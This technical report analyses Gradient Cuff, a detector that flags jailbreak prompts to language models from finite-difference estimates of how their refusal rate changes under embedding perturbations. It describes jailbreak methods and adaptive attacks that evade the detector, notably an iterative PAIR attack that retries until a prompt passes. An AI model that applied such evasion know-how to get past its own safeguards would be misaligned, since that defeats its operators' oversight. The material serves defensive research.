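# Finite-difference sensitivity signals for detecting manipulated prompts to language models, and how far they can be trusted

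## Refusal rates, perturbed prompts and finite differences

Finite-difference sensitivity signals are scores used to detect manipulated prompts to large language models. A detector runs a prompt through the model several times and counts how often the model refuses to answer. It then perturbs the prompt slightly, counts again, and divides the change in the refusal rate by the size of the perturbation. It treats a large quotient as a sign of manipulation. The best documented example is *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024).

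Numerical analysts have long used the same quotient to estimate the slope of a function that they can evaluate but cannot easily differentiate. With a language model, we can only estimate the refusal rate from a few random responses, so the quotient includes sampling noise as well as the error that comes from taking a step of finite size. Whether a detector can rely on the score depends on how large those errors are compared with the real difference between manipulated and ordinary prompts.

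### Jailbreak prompts

Developers train chat models to decline some requests, usually by fine-tuning them on example answers and then using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer. A jailbreak prompt is an input written to get round this training. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs", for instance to get past a refusal.

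Some attackers run an automatic search for a string of characters that makes a compliant answer more likely. Others write a role-play, or instructions that set the model's tendency to obey the user against its safety training. A request in an unusual encoding or a rare language may avoid refusal because safety training covered such text poorly. Attackers also use a second language model to revise the prompt repeatedly until it works.

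FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested the safeguards of four leading models for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but breaking the safeguards of either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. Many deployments therefore add a guardrail, which *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes as an external layer that monitors and controls what passes between user and model without changing the model's weights. A finite-difference detector is a guardrail that uses the protected model's own refusals as evidence.

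### Refusal as a probability

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers representing that token. In the 7-billion-parameter models most relevant to this report, the list has d = 4,096 entries. The model uses the embeddings to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. The sampling temperature sets how random the draw is. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most probable token, and higher temperatures make less probable tokens more likely.

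When a model samples its answer, one early token can determine whether it refuses. Suppose that, for some prompt, the model gives a 60% chance to an opening word that leads into an apology and a 40% chance to "Sure". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the same prompt can produce a refusal in one run and an answer in the next. It therefore makes sense to describe the model's behaviour with a refusal probability, p(x), the chance that the model refuses prompt x when it samples its answer at random. Hu and colleagues use the complement, φ(x) = 1 − p(x), which is the chance that the model does not refuse, and call it the refusal loss.

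Even requests without any jailbreak show this randomness. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token. With 10,000 random samples per request, 74.0% of them produced at least one harmful response. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Many of these requests therefore have a refusal probability close to but below 1. The effect also appears with far fewer samples. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested harmful prompts under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, and the verdict changed on 18 to 28% of them, depending on the model.

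Gradient Cuff counts a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a short list, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". This rule is easy to compute but crude. In an experiment from *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a model answered each of 50 unmodified requests 100 times at temperature 0.8. A keyword rule found at least one successful attempt for all 50 requests. Two other automatic judges found one for 80% and 50% of the requests, and manual inspection found one for about 42%. When φ(x) is measured with keywords, it is therefore the chance that a response contains none of the listed phrases, which can be much higher than the chance that the response is harmful.

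Miscounting refusals matters less for a sensitivity score than for a count of successful attacks, because an error that stays the same before and after the perturbation cancels in the subtraction. The error does not cancel if the perturbation changes how the model words its refusals.

The detector estimates φ(x) by sampling N responses, applying the rule to each, and computing f(x), the share that are not refusals. For example, if three of ten responses are refusals, f(x) = 0.7.

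### Slopes from function values

The derivative of a function of one variable is the rate at which the function changes as its input changes. A function of many variables has one such rate for each variable, and the gradient is the list of these rates. The length of the gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is the rate of change in the steepest direction, so it is a natural measure of sensitivity.

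When no formula for the derivative is at hand, two function values will give an approximation. For a function g, a point t and a small step h, the forward difference is

(g(t + h) − g(t)) / h

and the central difference steps to both sides:

(g(t + h) − g(t − h)) / (2h).

Take g(t) = t³ at t = 1, where the exact slope is 3.

| Step h | Forward difference | Central difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 3.25 |
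| 0.1 | 3.31 | 3.01 |
| 0.01 | 3.0301 | 3.0001 |

Cutting the step h from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the forward error about ten times smaller and the central error a hundred times smaller. For smooth functions, the forward error generally shrinks in proportion to h and the central error in proportion to h². However, central differences require two new function evaluations per direction, while forward differences require only one because they can all share the value at the starting point.

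For a prompt, the input that moves is the set of embeddings. The detector draws a random direction u, a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers, and multiplies it by a small number μ, the perturbation radius. Gradient Cuff adds the same vector μu to the embedding of every token, so its gradient has 4,096 entries however long the prompt is. If x + μu stands for the prompt moved in this way, the forward difference is

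(φ(x + μu) − φ(x)) / μ,

with f in place of φ in practice. It approximates the slope along u only. To approximate the whole gradient, the detector multiplies each slope by its direction and combines the results over several directions.

Such an approximation, which uses only function values, is called a zeroth-order estimate. The technique comes from optimization. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a loop of three steps: estimate the gradient, compute a descent direction, and update the solution. A detector performs only the first step and must classify a prompt from a single estimate. This makes its task harder in one respect, because errors can't partly average out over many steps as they can in optimization.

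Backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in neural networks, works backwards through a computation and multiplies the derivatives of its steps. It cannot give a useful gradient for the refusal flag, because the model samples discrete tokens and the keyword rule turns the finished text into a 0 or a 1. With the random draws held fixed, a tiny shift in the embeddings either leaves the text unchanged or switches it to a different text, so the flag's derivative is zero almost everywhere and undefined where the flag jumps.

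The refusal probability φ changes smoothly with the embeddings if the model samples from its full range of tokens at a temperature above zero, because the probability of each response does. At temperature zero, φ is a step function with values 0 and 1, so its slope is uninformative. A developer with full access to the model can also estimate the gradient of φ by weighting each sampled response's flag by the gradient of that response's log probability, which backpropagation can compute. This estimate would still be an average over random responses, and finite-difference detectors don't use it.

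### Errors of the estimate and errors of the detector

If we repeat an estimate many times with fresh random draws, the bias is the difference between the average of those estimates and the true value. The variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their own average. An unbiased estimate can still be useless if its variance is large, so statisticians often judge estimates by the mean squared error, the average squared distance from the true value, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. If estimates of a true slope of 3 average 3.31 with a variance of 0.04, the mean squared error is 0.31² + 0.04, or about 0.136.

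The estimate f(x), the share of sampled responses that are not refusals, is unbiased, meaning that it averages to φ(x) over many repetitions. A finite difference built from such shares is generally a biased estimate of the slope, for the reason shown in the forward column of the table. A smaller step reduces this bias but magnifies the noise. Suppose every value of t³ had an error of up to 0.05 in either direction. The numerator of the forward difference could then be wrong by up to 0.1, and the slope by up to 1 at h = 0.1 and up to 10 at h = 0.01.

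Users of a detector care about wrong verdicts, which need their own measures. The true positive rate is the share of malicious prompts that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign prompts that it flags. Wang and colleagues use the false positive rate to measure how much a guardrail burdens legitimate users. Neither rate means much alone, because a detector that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. Evaluations of whole models have the same problem, so the Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. Otherwise, a model that refused everything would score highest.

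A score can be a poor estimate of the gradient and still be useful for detection. If manipulated prompts score far above benign ones, a threshold between the two groups will work even when every score is a very inaccurate estimate of the gradient.

### The fragility hypothesis

A manipulated prompt is expected to score higher because small changes to it bring the refusal back. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) first observed this in *SmoothLLM* for adversarial suffixes, the machine-made strings that some attackers append to a harmful request. On the models Vicuna and Llama 2, random changes to the suffix's characters cut the attack's success rate by at least half at nearly every level of change they tried. With some types of change, altering 10% of the characters brought the success rate below 1%. Their mathematical analysis assumes that an attack fails exactly when k or more characters change.

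Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, give a reason to expect the pocket to be small. Attackers start with a request that the model refuses and revise it many times before it succeeds, which suggests that working jailbreaks are rare and surrounded by failed ones. To test this, they added noise to token embeddings at about 1,200 different strengths. At least one strength restored the refusal for every jailbreak prompt they sampled, across several kinds of attack, while none produced a refusal for benign prompts. Weak noise tended to leave the answer unchanged, and very strong noise produced gibberish.

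These results are good evidence that refusals lie close to working jailbreaks, but weaker evidence that a finite-difference score would detect those jailbreaks. Lin and colleagues searched for a disturbance that restored the refusal, and a detector that tries only a few random directions could miss it. If one random disturbance in twenty restored the refusal, ten independent tries would all miss with a probability of about 60%. Lin and colleagues also expected refusals to fill a middle band of noise strengths, but found that strengths that restored the refusal alternated with strengths that had no effect. The boundary between jailbreak and refusal is therefore irregular, and a score taken at one radius may differ from a score taken at a slightly different one. Keyword detectors also count gibberish as a non-refusal because it contains no apology.

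Refusals can be fragile too. *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026) tested two GPT-4-series models that refused more than 94% of the time overall. For about a third of the prompts that drew a refusal, at least one small change that kept the meaning removed the refusal. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewrites of a request can shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. But a hundredfold rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 adds only about one percentage point, too little to detect from ten responses. High sensitivity seems to be a property of prompts near the border between refusal and compliance, whichever side they are on and whoever wrote them. Harmless questions that sound dangerous may well be near that border too, so one would expect them to cause false alarms.

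### What the designer chooses

The designer of a finite-difference detector chooses the perturbation radius μ, the number P of random directions to try in a 4,096-dimensional space, and the number N of responses to sample at each point. A large μ adds bias and eventually makes the model's output nonsensical, while a small μ amplifies sampling noise because the noise is divided by μ. A larger N gives a more precise estimate of the refusal rate at the original prompt and at each perturbed copy. With forward differences, the detector needs N(P + 1) responses for each prompt it examines in full, so ten directions with ten responses per point require 110 responses.

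## How Gradient Cuff turns refusals into a detection score

Hu and colleagues presented Gradient Cuff at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. The detector checks each prompt in two steps before the user receives an answer. It first rejects prompts that the model already refuses most of the time. It then perturbs the remaining prompts and rejects those whose refusal rate changes too much.

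The main experiments used a perturbation radius of μ = 0.02, P = 10 directions and N = 10 responses per point. The models sampled at temperature 0.6 and drew each token only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to 90%. This cut-off slightly weakens the case for treating φ as smooth, because a tiny shift in the embeddings can push a token out of the set and drop its probability abruptly to zero.

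### The first step: a vote among ten responses

The detector samples ten responses to the unmodified prompt and applies the keyword rule to each. The rule counts a response as a refusal if any of ten phrases appears anywhere in it. One of these phrases is the single word "Sorry", so a response that drafts a letter of apology, as the user asked, may be counted as a refusal.

The detector rejects the prompt if f(x), the share of non-refusals, is below 0.5. With ten responses, that means six or more refusals. A prompt with five refusals goes on to the second step.

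A vote over ten responses is imprecise. A prompt with a refusal probability of 0.7 still passes about 15% of the time, and one with a refusal probability of 0.3 fails about 5% of the time. A larger N would reduce these errors, but it wouldn't help catch a jailbreak that works on most attempts, because the true φ(x) of such a prompt is above 0.5. The second step is meant to catch those prompts.

### The second step: the length of an estimated gradient

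Hu and colleagues got the idea for the second step from plotting the average of f over their test prompts as they moved the prompts' embeddings up to 0.02 units along each of two random directions. The surface was steeper for malicious prompts than for benign ones. All the malicious prompts in the plot came from GCG, an attack that appends a machine-made suffix to the request, so the plot doesn't show whether the same is true of jailbreaks written in fluent prose.

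For each prompt that passes the vote, the detector draws ten Gaussian vectors uᵢ and makes ten perturbed copies, adding μuᵢ to every token embedding in copy i. Hu and colleagues use the same vector for all tokens because they represent the prompt by the average of its token embeddings, and adding a vector to every token moves the average by that vector. By the chain rule, the gradient for this shared shift is the sum of the individual tokens' gradients. If moving one token would raise the refusal rate and moving another the same way would lower it, the two effects can cancel, in which case the score reflects neither.

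The detector then samples ten responses to each copy, computes f(x + μuᵢ), and combines the results:

g(x) = Σ [(f(x + μuᵢ) − f(x)) / μ] uᵢ, summed over i = 1, …, P.

The part in square brackets is the forward difference along uᵢ, so each term of the sum points along uᵢ if f rose and in the opposite direction if f fell. The gradient-norm score is the length ‖g(x)‖, and the detector rejects the prompt if it exceeds a threshold t.

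Subtracting f(x) doesn't change the expected result, because the random vectors average to zero. But as *Derivative-Free Optimization via Adaptive Sampling Strategies* (2024) points out, without the subtraction the estimate can become arbitrarily large when the radius is small. If f were 0.9 everywhere, for example, each term would be 45uᵢ instead of zero.

The first step uses 10 of the N(P + 1) = 110 responses, and the second uses the other 100. If the prompt passes both steps, the model generates one more response for the user.

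### One prompt worked through by hand

Suppose the model refuses an invented prompt in two of its first ten responses. Then f(x) = 0.8, and the prompt passes the vote. The ten perturbed copies might give these counts:

| Copy | Refusals out of 10 | f(x + μu) | Change from 0.8 | Slope (change ÷ 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 | −5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −30 |
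| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.1 | +5 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | −0.3 | −15 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −40 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −10 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −20 |

We can estimate the length of g(x) without writing out its 4,096 components. Gaussian vectors in this many dimensions each have a length close to √4,096 = 64, and any two are nearly perpendicular, so Pythagoras' theorem approximately applies. The squared slopes add up to 3,275, so the sum of the ten vectors, each multiplied by its slope, has a length of about √3,275 × 64, or 3,663. g(x) is the average over the ten directions, so its length is about 366.

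Hu and colleagues report thresholds of about 131 for Vicuna and 429 for LLaMA-2, so on the averaged scale, Gradient Cuff would flag that prompt on Vicuna but not on LLaMA-2. Squaring the slopes removes their signs, so copy 4, which the model refused less often than the original, raises the score as much as copy 1.

A model may answer a harmless prompt in 109 of the 110 responses and refuse once. If the refusal falls in a perturbed copy, only one slope differs from zero, and the averaged score is about 32. If it falls among the ten responses to the original prompt, f(x) drops to 0.9, all ten slopes become +5, and the score is about 101. The effect is three times as large because every difference uses the same f(x). Hu and colleagues set a default threshold of 100 in their published code.

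### A sum on paper and an average in the results

The printed formula doesn't divide by P, though most versions of the estimator do. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019) describe the estimator as a sample average over directions in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, which Hu and colleagues cite as a model for their own version.

Hu and colleagues' program almost certainly divides the sum by P, giving an average. The largest possible changes occur when the model answers the original prompt all ten times and refuses every perturbed copy all ten times, which makes each slope −50. The sum would then have a length of about 50 × 64 × √10, or 10,119, and the average a length of about 1,012. The highest score in the percentiles that Hu and colleagues report is 1,013.24, which is close to the length of the average.

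The missing factor of 1/P doesn't change any verdict as long as the threshold is on the same scale as the scores. But anyone who implements the printed formula with P = 10 and copies a published threshold would get scores ten times too large for that threshold. The factor also matters for the paper's Theorem 1, which bounds the distance between g(x) and the true gradient, because without it the expected estimate grows in proportion to P instead of staying near the gradient.

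### Setting the threshold on benign prompts

The operator chooses a target σ for the false positive rate, such as 5%, and runs the detector on a validation set of benign prompts. Rejections from both steps count towards the target. With 1,000 validation prompts and a 5% target, the detector may reject up to 50. If the vote rejects 12 of them, 38 rejections remain for the second step. The operator sorts the gradient-norm scores of the other 988 prompts from high to low and sets t to the 39th, so that at most 38 prompts score strictly above it.

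This procedure uses no jailbreak prompts, so the operator doesn't need examples of an attack to defend against it. But it doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch any particular share of attacks, and it controls false alarms only for prompts like those in the validation set. Hu and colleagues took their validation prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with different models, after removing toxic, incomplete and non-instruction prompts. One of the remaining prompts asks for Python code to extract entries from a file, and another asks for a comic love poem. Such a set probably contains few harmless questions that sound dangerous, which one would expect to cause false alarms.

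### Detection rates in the original experiment

Hu and colleagues tested the detector on LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B-V1.5, a version of LLaMA-2 that other developers fine-tuned on 70,000 user conversations. Both models date from 2023, so these 2024 results are weak evidence of how the detector would perform on current models. Later papers, such as *SelfGrader* (2026), still use the method as a baseline on newer models.

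Hu and colleagues created the malicious prompts by disguising 100 instructions from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with each of six attacks. They set aside 100 benign prompts from Chatbot Arena for testing and averaged the results over five random seeds. With a target false positive rate of 5%, the true positive rate was 0.883 on LLaMA-2 and 0.743 on Vicuna. The actual false positive rates were 0.022 and 0.034, each with a standard error of nearly 0.02 because there were only 100 benign prompts.

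The averages conceal large differences between attacks:

| Attack | What it does to the request | LLaMA-2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Appends an optimized string of characters | 0.988 | 0.892 |
| AutoDAN | Evolves a fluent prompt with a genetic algorithm | 0.842 | 0.492 |
| PAIR | Has a second language model revise the prompt after each failure | 0.770 | 0.694 |
| TAP | Works like PAIR but explores a branching tree of revisions | 0.950 | 0.570 |
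| Base64 | Encodes the text as a string of letters, digits and symbols | 0.802 | 1.000 |
| LRL | Translates it into German, French, Swedish or Chinese | 0.946 | 0.811 |
| Average | | 0.883 | 0.743 |

On Vicuna, the detector stopped every Base64 prompt but fewer than half of the AutoDAN prompts. SmoothLLM, the other perturbation method, alters characters in the prompt and stopped none of the AutoDAN prompts on Vicuna. Fluent jailbreaks may keep working across a wider range of changes than optimized strings do, so that a small disturbance rarely brings the refusal back. Many AutoDAN prompts also seem to have scored only just above the threshold. When Hu and colleagues lowered the target on Vicuna from 5% to 3.4%, detection of AutoDAN fell from 0.492 to 0.240, while detection of Base64 stayed at 0.988.

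The perfect Base64 result deserves some suspicion, because a small model that can't decode the text may answer "I'm sorry, I don't understand", which the keyword rule counts as a refusal. If the perturbation makes that reply more common, the score rises even though no safeguard has been restored. Hu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They found that, without any defence, the keyword rule counted 76.7% of Vicuna's replies to the jailbreak prompts as non-refusals, but GPT-4, acting as judge, considered only 46.4% of the attacks successful. Gradient Cuff lowered GPT-4's figure to 13.0%, so the detector also stopped attacks that had produced harmful answers. For LLaMA-2, GPT-4's figure fell from 16.2% to 2.8%.

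### The contribution of the second step

The published rates include refusals that didn't come from the detector. Hu and colleagues count a prompt as refused if either step rejects it, or if it passes both steps and the model then refuses in its final answer. Without any defense, Vicuna refused 23.3% of the jailbreak prompts. The share that Gradient Cuff itself flags must therefore be somewhat lower than the reported true positive rate, but the paper doesn't give it separately.

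A test without the second step gives a better idea of what the gradient-norm score adds. Hu and colleagues removed that step and left everything else unchanged:

| Version | LLaMA-2: true positives | LLaMA-2: false positives | Vicuna: true positives | Vicuna: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First step only | 0.698 | 0.012 | 0.296 | 0.008 |
| Both steps, 1% target | 0.797 | 0.012 | 0.536 | 0.010 |
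| Both steps, 5% target | 0.883 | 0.022 | 0.743 | 0.034 |

On Vicuna, the vote raised the refusal rate only from 0.233 to 0.296, and the second step raised it to 0.743. On LLaMA-2, the vote and the model's own refusals accounted for most of the total refusal rate, and the second step added 0.185.

Those gains differ in absolute size but are nearly equal as a share of the jailbreak prompts that the first step missed. At the 5% target, the second step cut the proportion of jailbreak prompts that received an answer from 0.302 to 0.117 on LLaMA-2, a fall of 61%, and from 0.704 to 0.257 on Vicuna, a fall of 63%. At the 1% target, the falls were 33% and 34%. The close match could be a coincidence, since there are only two models and one is derived from the other's base model. Still, it suggests that LLaMA-2's higher detection rate is due more to its readiness to refuse than to a more informative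 gradient.

The ablation is the strongest evidence in the paper that the score carries a usable signal. At the 1% target, the score stopped about a third of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have received an answer, and the false positive rate on the test prompts barely changed. The ablation doesn't show whether the gradient estimate is accurate, or whether a simpler summary of the same refusal counts would have worked as well.

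### Comparisons with other defences

SmoothLLM had the lowest false positive rates, 0.004 on LLaMA-2 and zero on Vicuna, with true positive rates of 0.763 and 0.413. A perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, had true positive rates of 0.732 and 0.401 and false positive rates just above 0.05. Gradient Cuff had clearly higher true positive rates than both, especially on Vicuna.

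The comparison with Llama Guard, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, was much closer. Llama Guard had true positive rates of 0.760 on LLaMA-2 and 0.773 on Vicuna, with a false positive rate of 0.040 on each. Much of its shortfall on LLaMA-2 came from Base64-encoded prompts, of which it caught only 4%. Its average true positive rate on the other five attacks was 0.904 on LLaMA-2 and 0.829 on Vicuna, compared with 0.899 and 0.692 for Gradient Cuff. An operator who could block encoded text by other means would therefore have had little reason to prefer Gradient Cuff on these two models, unless they could not run a second model.

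Hu and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two models outside the LLaMA family. Gradient Cuff raised the refusal rate for Base64 prompts from 0.01 to 0.66 on Gemma-7B and from 0.03 to 1.00 on Qwen2-7B. For GCG prompts optimized against Vicuna, the rate rose from 0.89 to 0.91 on Gemma and from 0.76 to 0.97 on Qwen2. The test included no AutoDAN, PAIR or TAP prompts, so it does not show how the method handles fluent jailbreaks on those models.

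### Attackers who know about the detector

The rates so far are for attacks that weren't designed to evade Gradient Cuff. Hu and colleagues also adapted three of the attacks to evade it. The adapted GCG searches for a suffix that works on both the original prompt and copies with Gaussian noise added to their embeddings, which should flatten the refusal loss around the prompt. This requires access to the model's weights, and it lowered detection on Vicuna only slightly, from 0.892 to 0.880. A suffix that must work on all the noisy copies is harder to find.

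The modified PAIR attack is simpler. Whenever Gradient Cuff rejects a prompt, the attacking model receives a standard refusal and tries again, and the search ends only when a prompt passes the detector and elicits a harmful answer. Against this attack, detection on Vicuna fell from 0.694 to 0.356, while on LLaMA-2 it was nearly unchanged, at 0.778 compared with 0.770. The attacker needs no knowledge of gradients or embeddings, only the ability to submit prompts and read the replies.

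## Bias from the size of the perturbation

Gradient Cuff estimates the slope of φ at a prompt from refusal rates at two points some distance apart. φ can bend between those points, so the estimate can be wrong even with exact refusal rates. The size of this error depends on the radius μ, how sharply φ bends, and the number of dimensions.

### The error in a single slope

A Taylor expansion expresses the value of a smooth function at a nearby point through its derivatives at the starting point. Along a direction u,

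φ(x + μu) = φ(x) + μ u·∇φ(x) + (μ²/2) uᵀHu + (μ³/6) T + …

Here u·∇φ(x) is the slope along u, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and T is the third derivative along u. Subtracting φ(x) and dividing by μ gives the forward difference:

u·∇φ(x) + (μ/2) uᵀHu + …

The first term is the slope that the detector is meant to measure. The second is the leading error, which shrinks in proportion to μ. The central difference also uses φ(x − μu), whose expansion has the same second-derivative term, so the subtraction cancels it and leaves an error of about (μ²/6) T. For t³ at t = 1, where the second derivative is 6, the leading error term of the forward difference at a step of 0.1 is about 0.1/2 × 6 = 0.3, and the actual error is 0.31.

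Under the usual conditions, given in *Enhanced Balancing of Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Stochastic Estimation* (Lam, Zhang and Zhang, 2019), the function must have two continuous derivatives for forward differences to have an error of order μ, and three for central differences to have an error of order μ².

In 4,096 dimensions, the second-derivative term can be large even when μ is small. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the slope u·∇φ(x) is typically no larger than the gradient's length, even though u is about 64 units long. But uᵀHu adds up the curvature in all 4,096 dimensions. If φ curves downwards with second derivative −c in every dimension, the error in each forward difference is about −41c.

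A very reliable jailbreak may resemble this case. φ can't exceed 1, so a prompt that the model always answers is at a maximum of φ, where the gradient of a smooth function is zero. Suppose φ falls to 0.5 at every perturbed copy. Each forward difference is then −0.5/0.02 = −25, and ten of them give an averaged score of about 25 × 64/√10, or 506, which is above both thresholds that Hu and colleagues report. Central differences, which are more accurate, would all be zero, like the true gradient, so a detector that used them would miss this jailbreak. The existing detector would catch it only because of the error in its forward differences.

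### A bound for the whole gradient

Bounding the error of the whole gradient requires a limit on how fast the gradient can change. Mathematicians usually write this limit as a number L such that

‖∇φ(x) − ∇φ(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for any two points x and y. If φ is a flat slope, L is zero. If refusals appear abruptly over a short distance, L is large.

The estimator's average over all random directions is the average gradient at the perturbed points x + μu. Each of those gradients differs from ∇φ(x) by at most Lμ‖u‖, and the average length of u is at most √d, so the bias is at most √d·L·μ. *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization* gives this bound and, for functions whose second derivatives change at a rate of at most M, a second bound of d·M·μ². Both bounds apply to forward and central differences, which have the same average because u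 and −u are equally likely. Central differences therefore improve the individual slopes without reducing the bias of the averaged vector.

With μ = 0.02 and d = 4,096, the first bound is 1.28L. Hu and colleagues assume that L is finite but don't estimate it. However, φ stays between 0 and 1, so a steep slope must flatten before φ leaves that range. For a gradient of length G, this requires L to be at least G². The bound on the bias is then at least 1.28G², which is larger than G whenever G exceeds 0.78.

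A gradient of length 0.78 is small for this purpose, because one random step then typically changes the refusal rate by only 0.02 × 0.78, or about 1.6 percentage points. For a typical change of ten points, or one response in ten, the gradient would need a length of about 5, and the bound would then allow an error of at least 32. The actual bias may be much smaller, but when a prompt's refusal rate changes enough for the detector to detect, the bound doesn't guarantee that the estimate is close to the gradient.

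More model calls wouldn't reduce this bias. Hu and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that larger N and P reduce the approximation error, but in their proof that error includes the term √d·L·μ, which doesn't depend on N or P. Only a smaller radius reduces that term, but it also increases sampling noise.

Hu and colleagues' smooth plots of the refusal loss are weak evidence that L is small, because each plot shows an average over a whole test set. A hundred step functions with their steps in different places would also average to a gentle slope. The irregular boundary that Lin and colleagues found suggests that L is large for at least some jailbreaks.

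### The smoothed refusal loss

The estimator has a more natural target than ∇φ. The smoothed refusal loss φ_μ(x) is the average of φ(x + μu) over Gaussian directions u, and its gradient is

∇φ_μ(x) = (1/μ) E[φ(x + μu) u],

where E stands for the average over u. To derive this, write φ_μ as an integral over all perturbed points z, with each point weighted by a Gaussian density centred on x. Only the density depends on x. Differentiating it multiplies it by (z − x)/μ², which equals u/μ.

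Gradient Cuff also subtracts f(x) and uses f in place of φ, but neither changes the average. The averaged form of g(x) is therefore an unbiased estimate of ∇φ_μ but generally a biased estimate of ∇φ. This result applies to the vector g(x), not to its length, which the detector uses.

The derivation never differentiates φ, so φ may have jumps. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about image classifiers that output only a label. A language model at temperature zero is similar because its φ is a step function. No finite L applies to it, but φ_μ still has a gradient.

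Suppose the model answers every prompt on one side of a flat boundary and refuses every prompt on the other. For a prompt on the answering side, φ_μ is the probability that the prompt stays on that side after a random perturbation. Only the perturbation's component perpendicular to the boundary affects this probability, and the typical size of that component is μ.

| Distance to the boundary | φ_μ at μ = 0.02 | Length of ∇φ_μ at μ = 0.02 | Length of ∇φ_μ at μ = 0.01 |
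|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 19.9 | 39.9 |
| 0.02 | 0.84 | 12.1 | 5.4 |
| 0.04 | 0.98 | 2.7 | 0.01 |

Halving the radius reduces the bias in the last two rows, where the true gradient is zero, but only by making a prompt close to a refusal look like one far from any. At the boundary, the smoothed gradient grows without limit as μ shrinks. The usual advice to choose a small radius for a small bias therefore doesn't help with a step function. The radius sets the distance at which the detector can pick up a refusal, so a designer has to choose it with that distance in mind.

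Smoothing also limits how quickly the gradient of φ_μ can change. *Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Optimization* (2011) shows that if a function's slope never exceeds L₀, the gradient of its smoothed version changes by at most L₀/μ per unit of distance. With a larger radius μ, the function being estimated is smoother but may differ more from φ.

The estimator is unbiased for ∇φ_μ, but its estimates can still be inaccurate. Salman and colleagues used a version of this estimator, without the subtraction, to attack smoothed image classifiers. The attack was weak, and they suspected the estimate's variance was too high.

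### A limit on the smoothed gradient

Because φ lies between 0 and 1, the smoothed gradient can't be arbitrarily long. Let v be the unit vector in the direction of ∇φ_μ(x). Then

‖∇φ_μ(x)‖ = (1/μ) E[φ(x + μu)(v·u)]
≤ (1/μ) E[max(v·u, 0)] = 1/(μ√(2π)).

The inequality holds because the average is largest when φ equals 1 wherever v·u is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. The last step holds because v·u is a standard Gaussian variable, whose positive part averages 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. At μ = 0.02 the limit is about 19.9, regardless of the dimension or how abruptly the model switches to refusing. A prompt on a flat boundary reaches this limit, as the first row of the table shows.

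The same result appears in research on randomized smoothing, a defence for image classifiers that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each one, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that this label can't change within a certain distance of the image, without assuming anything about the original classifier. The worst case in their proof is also a flat decision boundary.

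Salman and colleagues gave a shorter proof using two lemmas. Restated for a radius of μ, the first limits the gradient to √(2/π)/μ, twice the value above, because its proof uses only the fact that the function's absolute value is at most 1. The second lemma is tighter. It limits the change in Φ⁻¹(φ_μ) to 1/μ per unit of distance, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian cumulative distribution. This gives the gradient limit of 19.9 when φ_μ = 0.5, but only 8.8 when φ_μ = 0.9 and 1.3 when φ_μ = 0.99.

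This limit is useful to Cohen and colleagues because an attacker must change the image a lot to alter the smoothed prediction, but it restricts a detector. If a jailbreak still gets an answer in 99% of responses to perturbed copies, the length of its smoothed gradient is at most 1.3, however steep φ may be in places. Gradient Cuff's thresholds of 131 and 429 are far above even the general limit, so a score that reaches them must come mostly from something other than the length of ∇φ_μ.

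### How far the embeddings move

A radius of 0.02 is the typical change in each entry of the embedding, so a whole token moves much further. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) lists 4,096 entries for LLaMA-2-7B, which means each token moves by about 0.02 × √4,096 = 1.28 units. The length of a Gaussian vector varies very little in so many dimensions, and about 95% of the perturbed copies move a given token by between 1.25 and 1.31 units. The detector therefore samples φ at the original prompt and in a thin shell around it, with almost nothing in between. In their experiments, Berahas and colleagues allowed for the longer step by dividing the radius by the average length of u before comparing Gaussian directions with steps along single coordinates.

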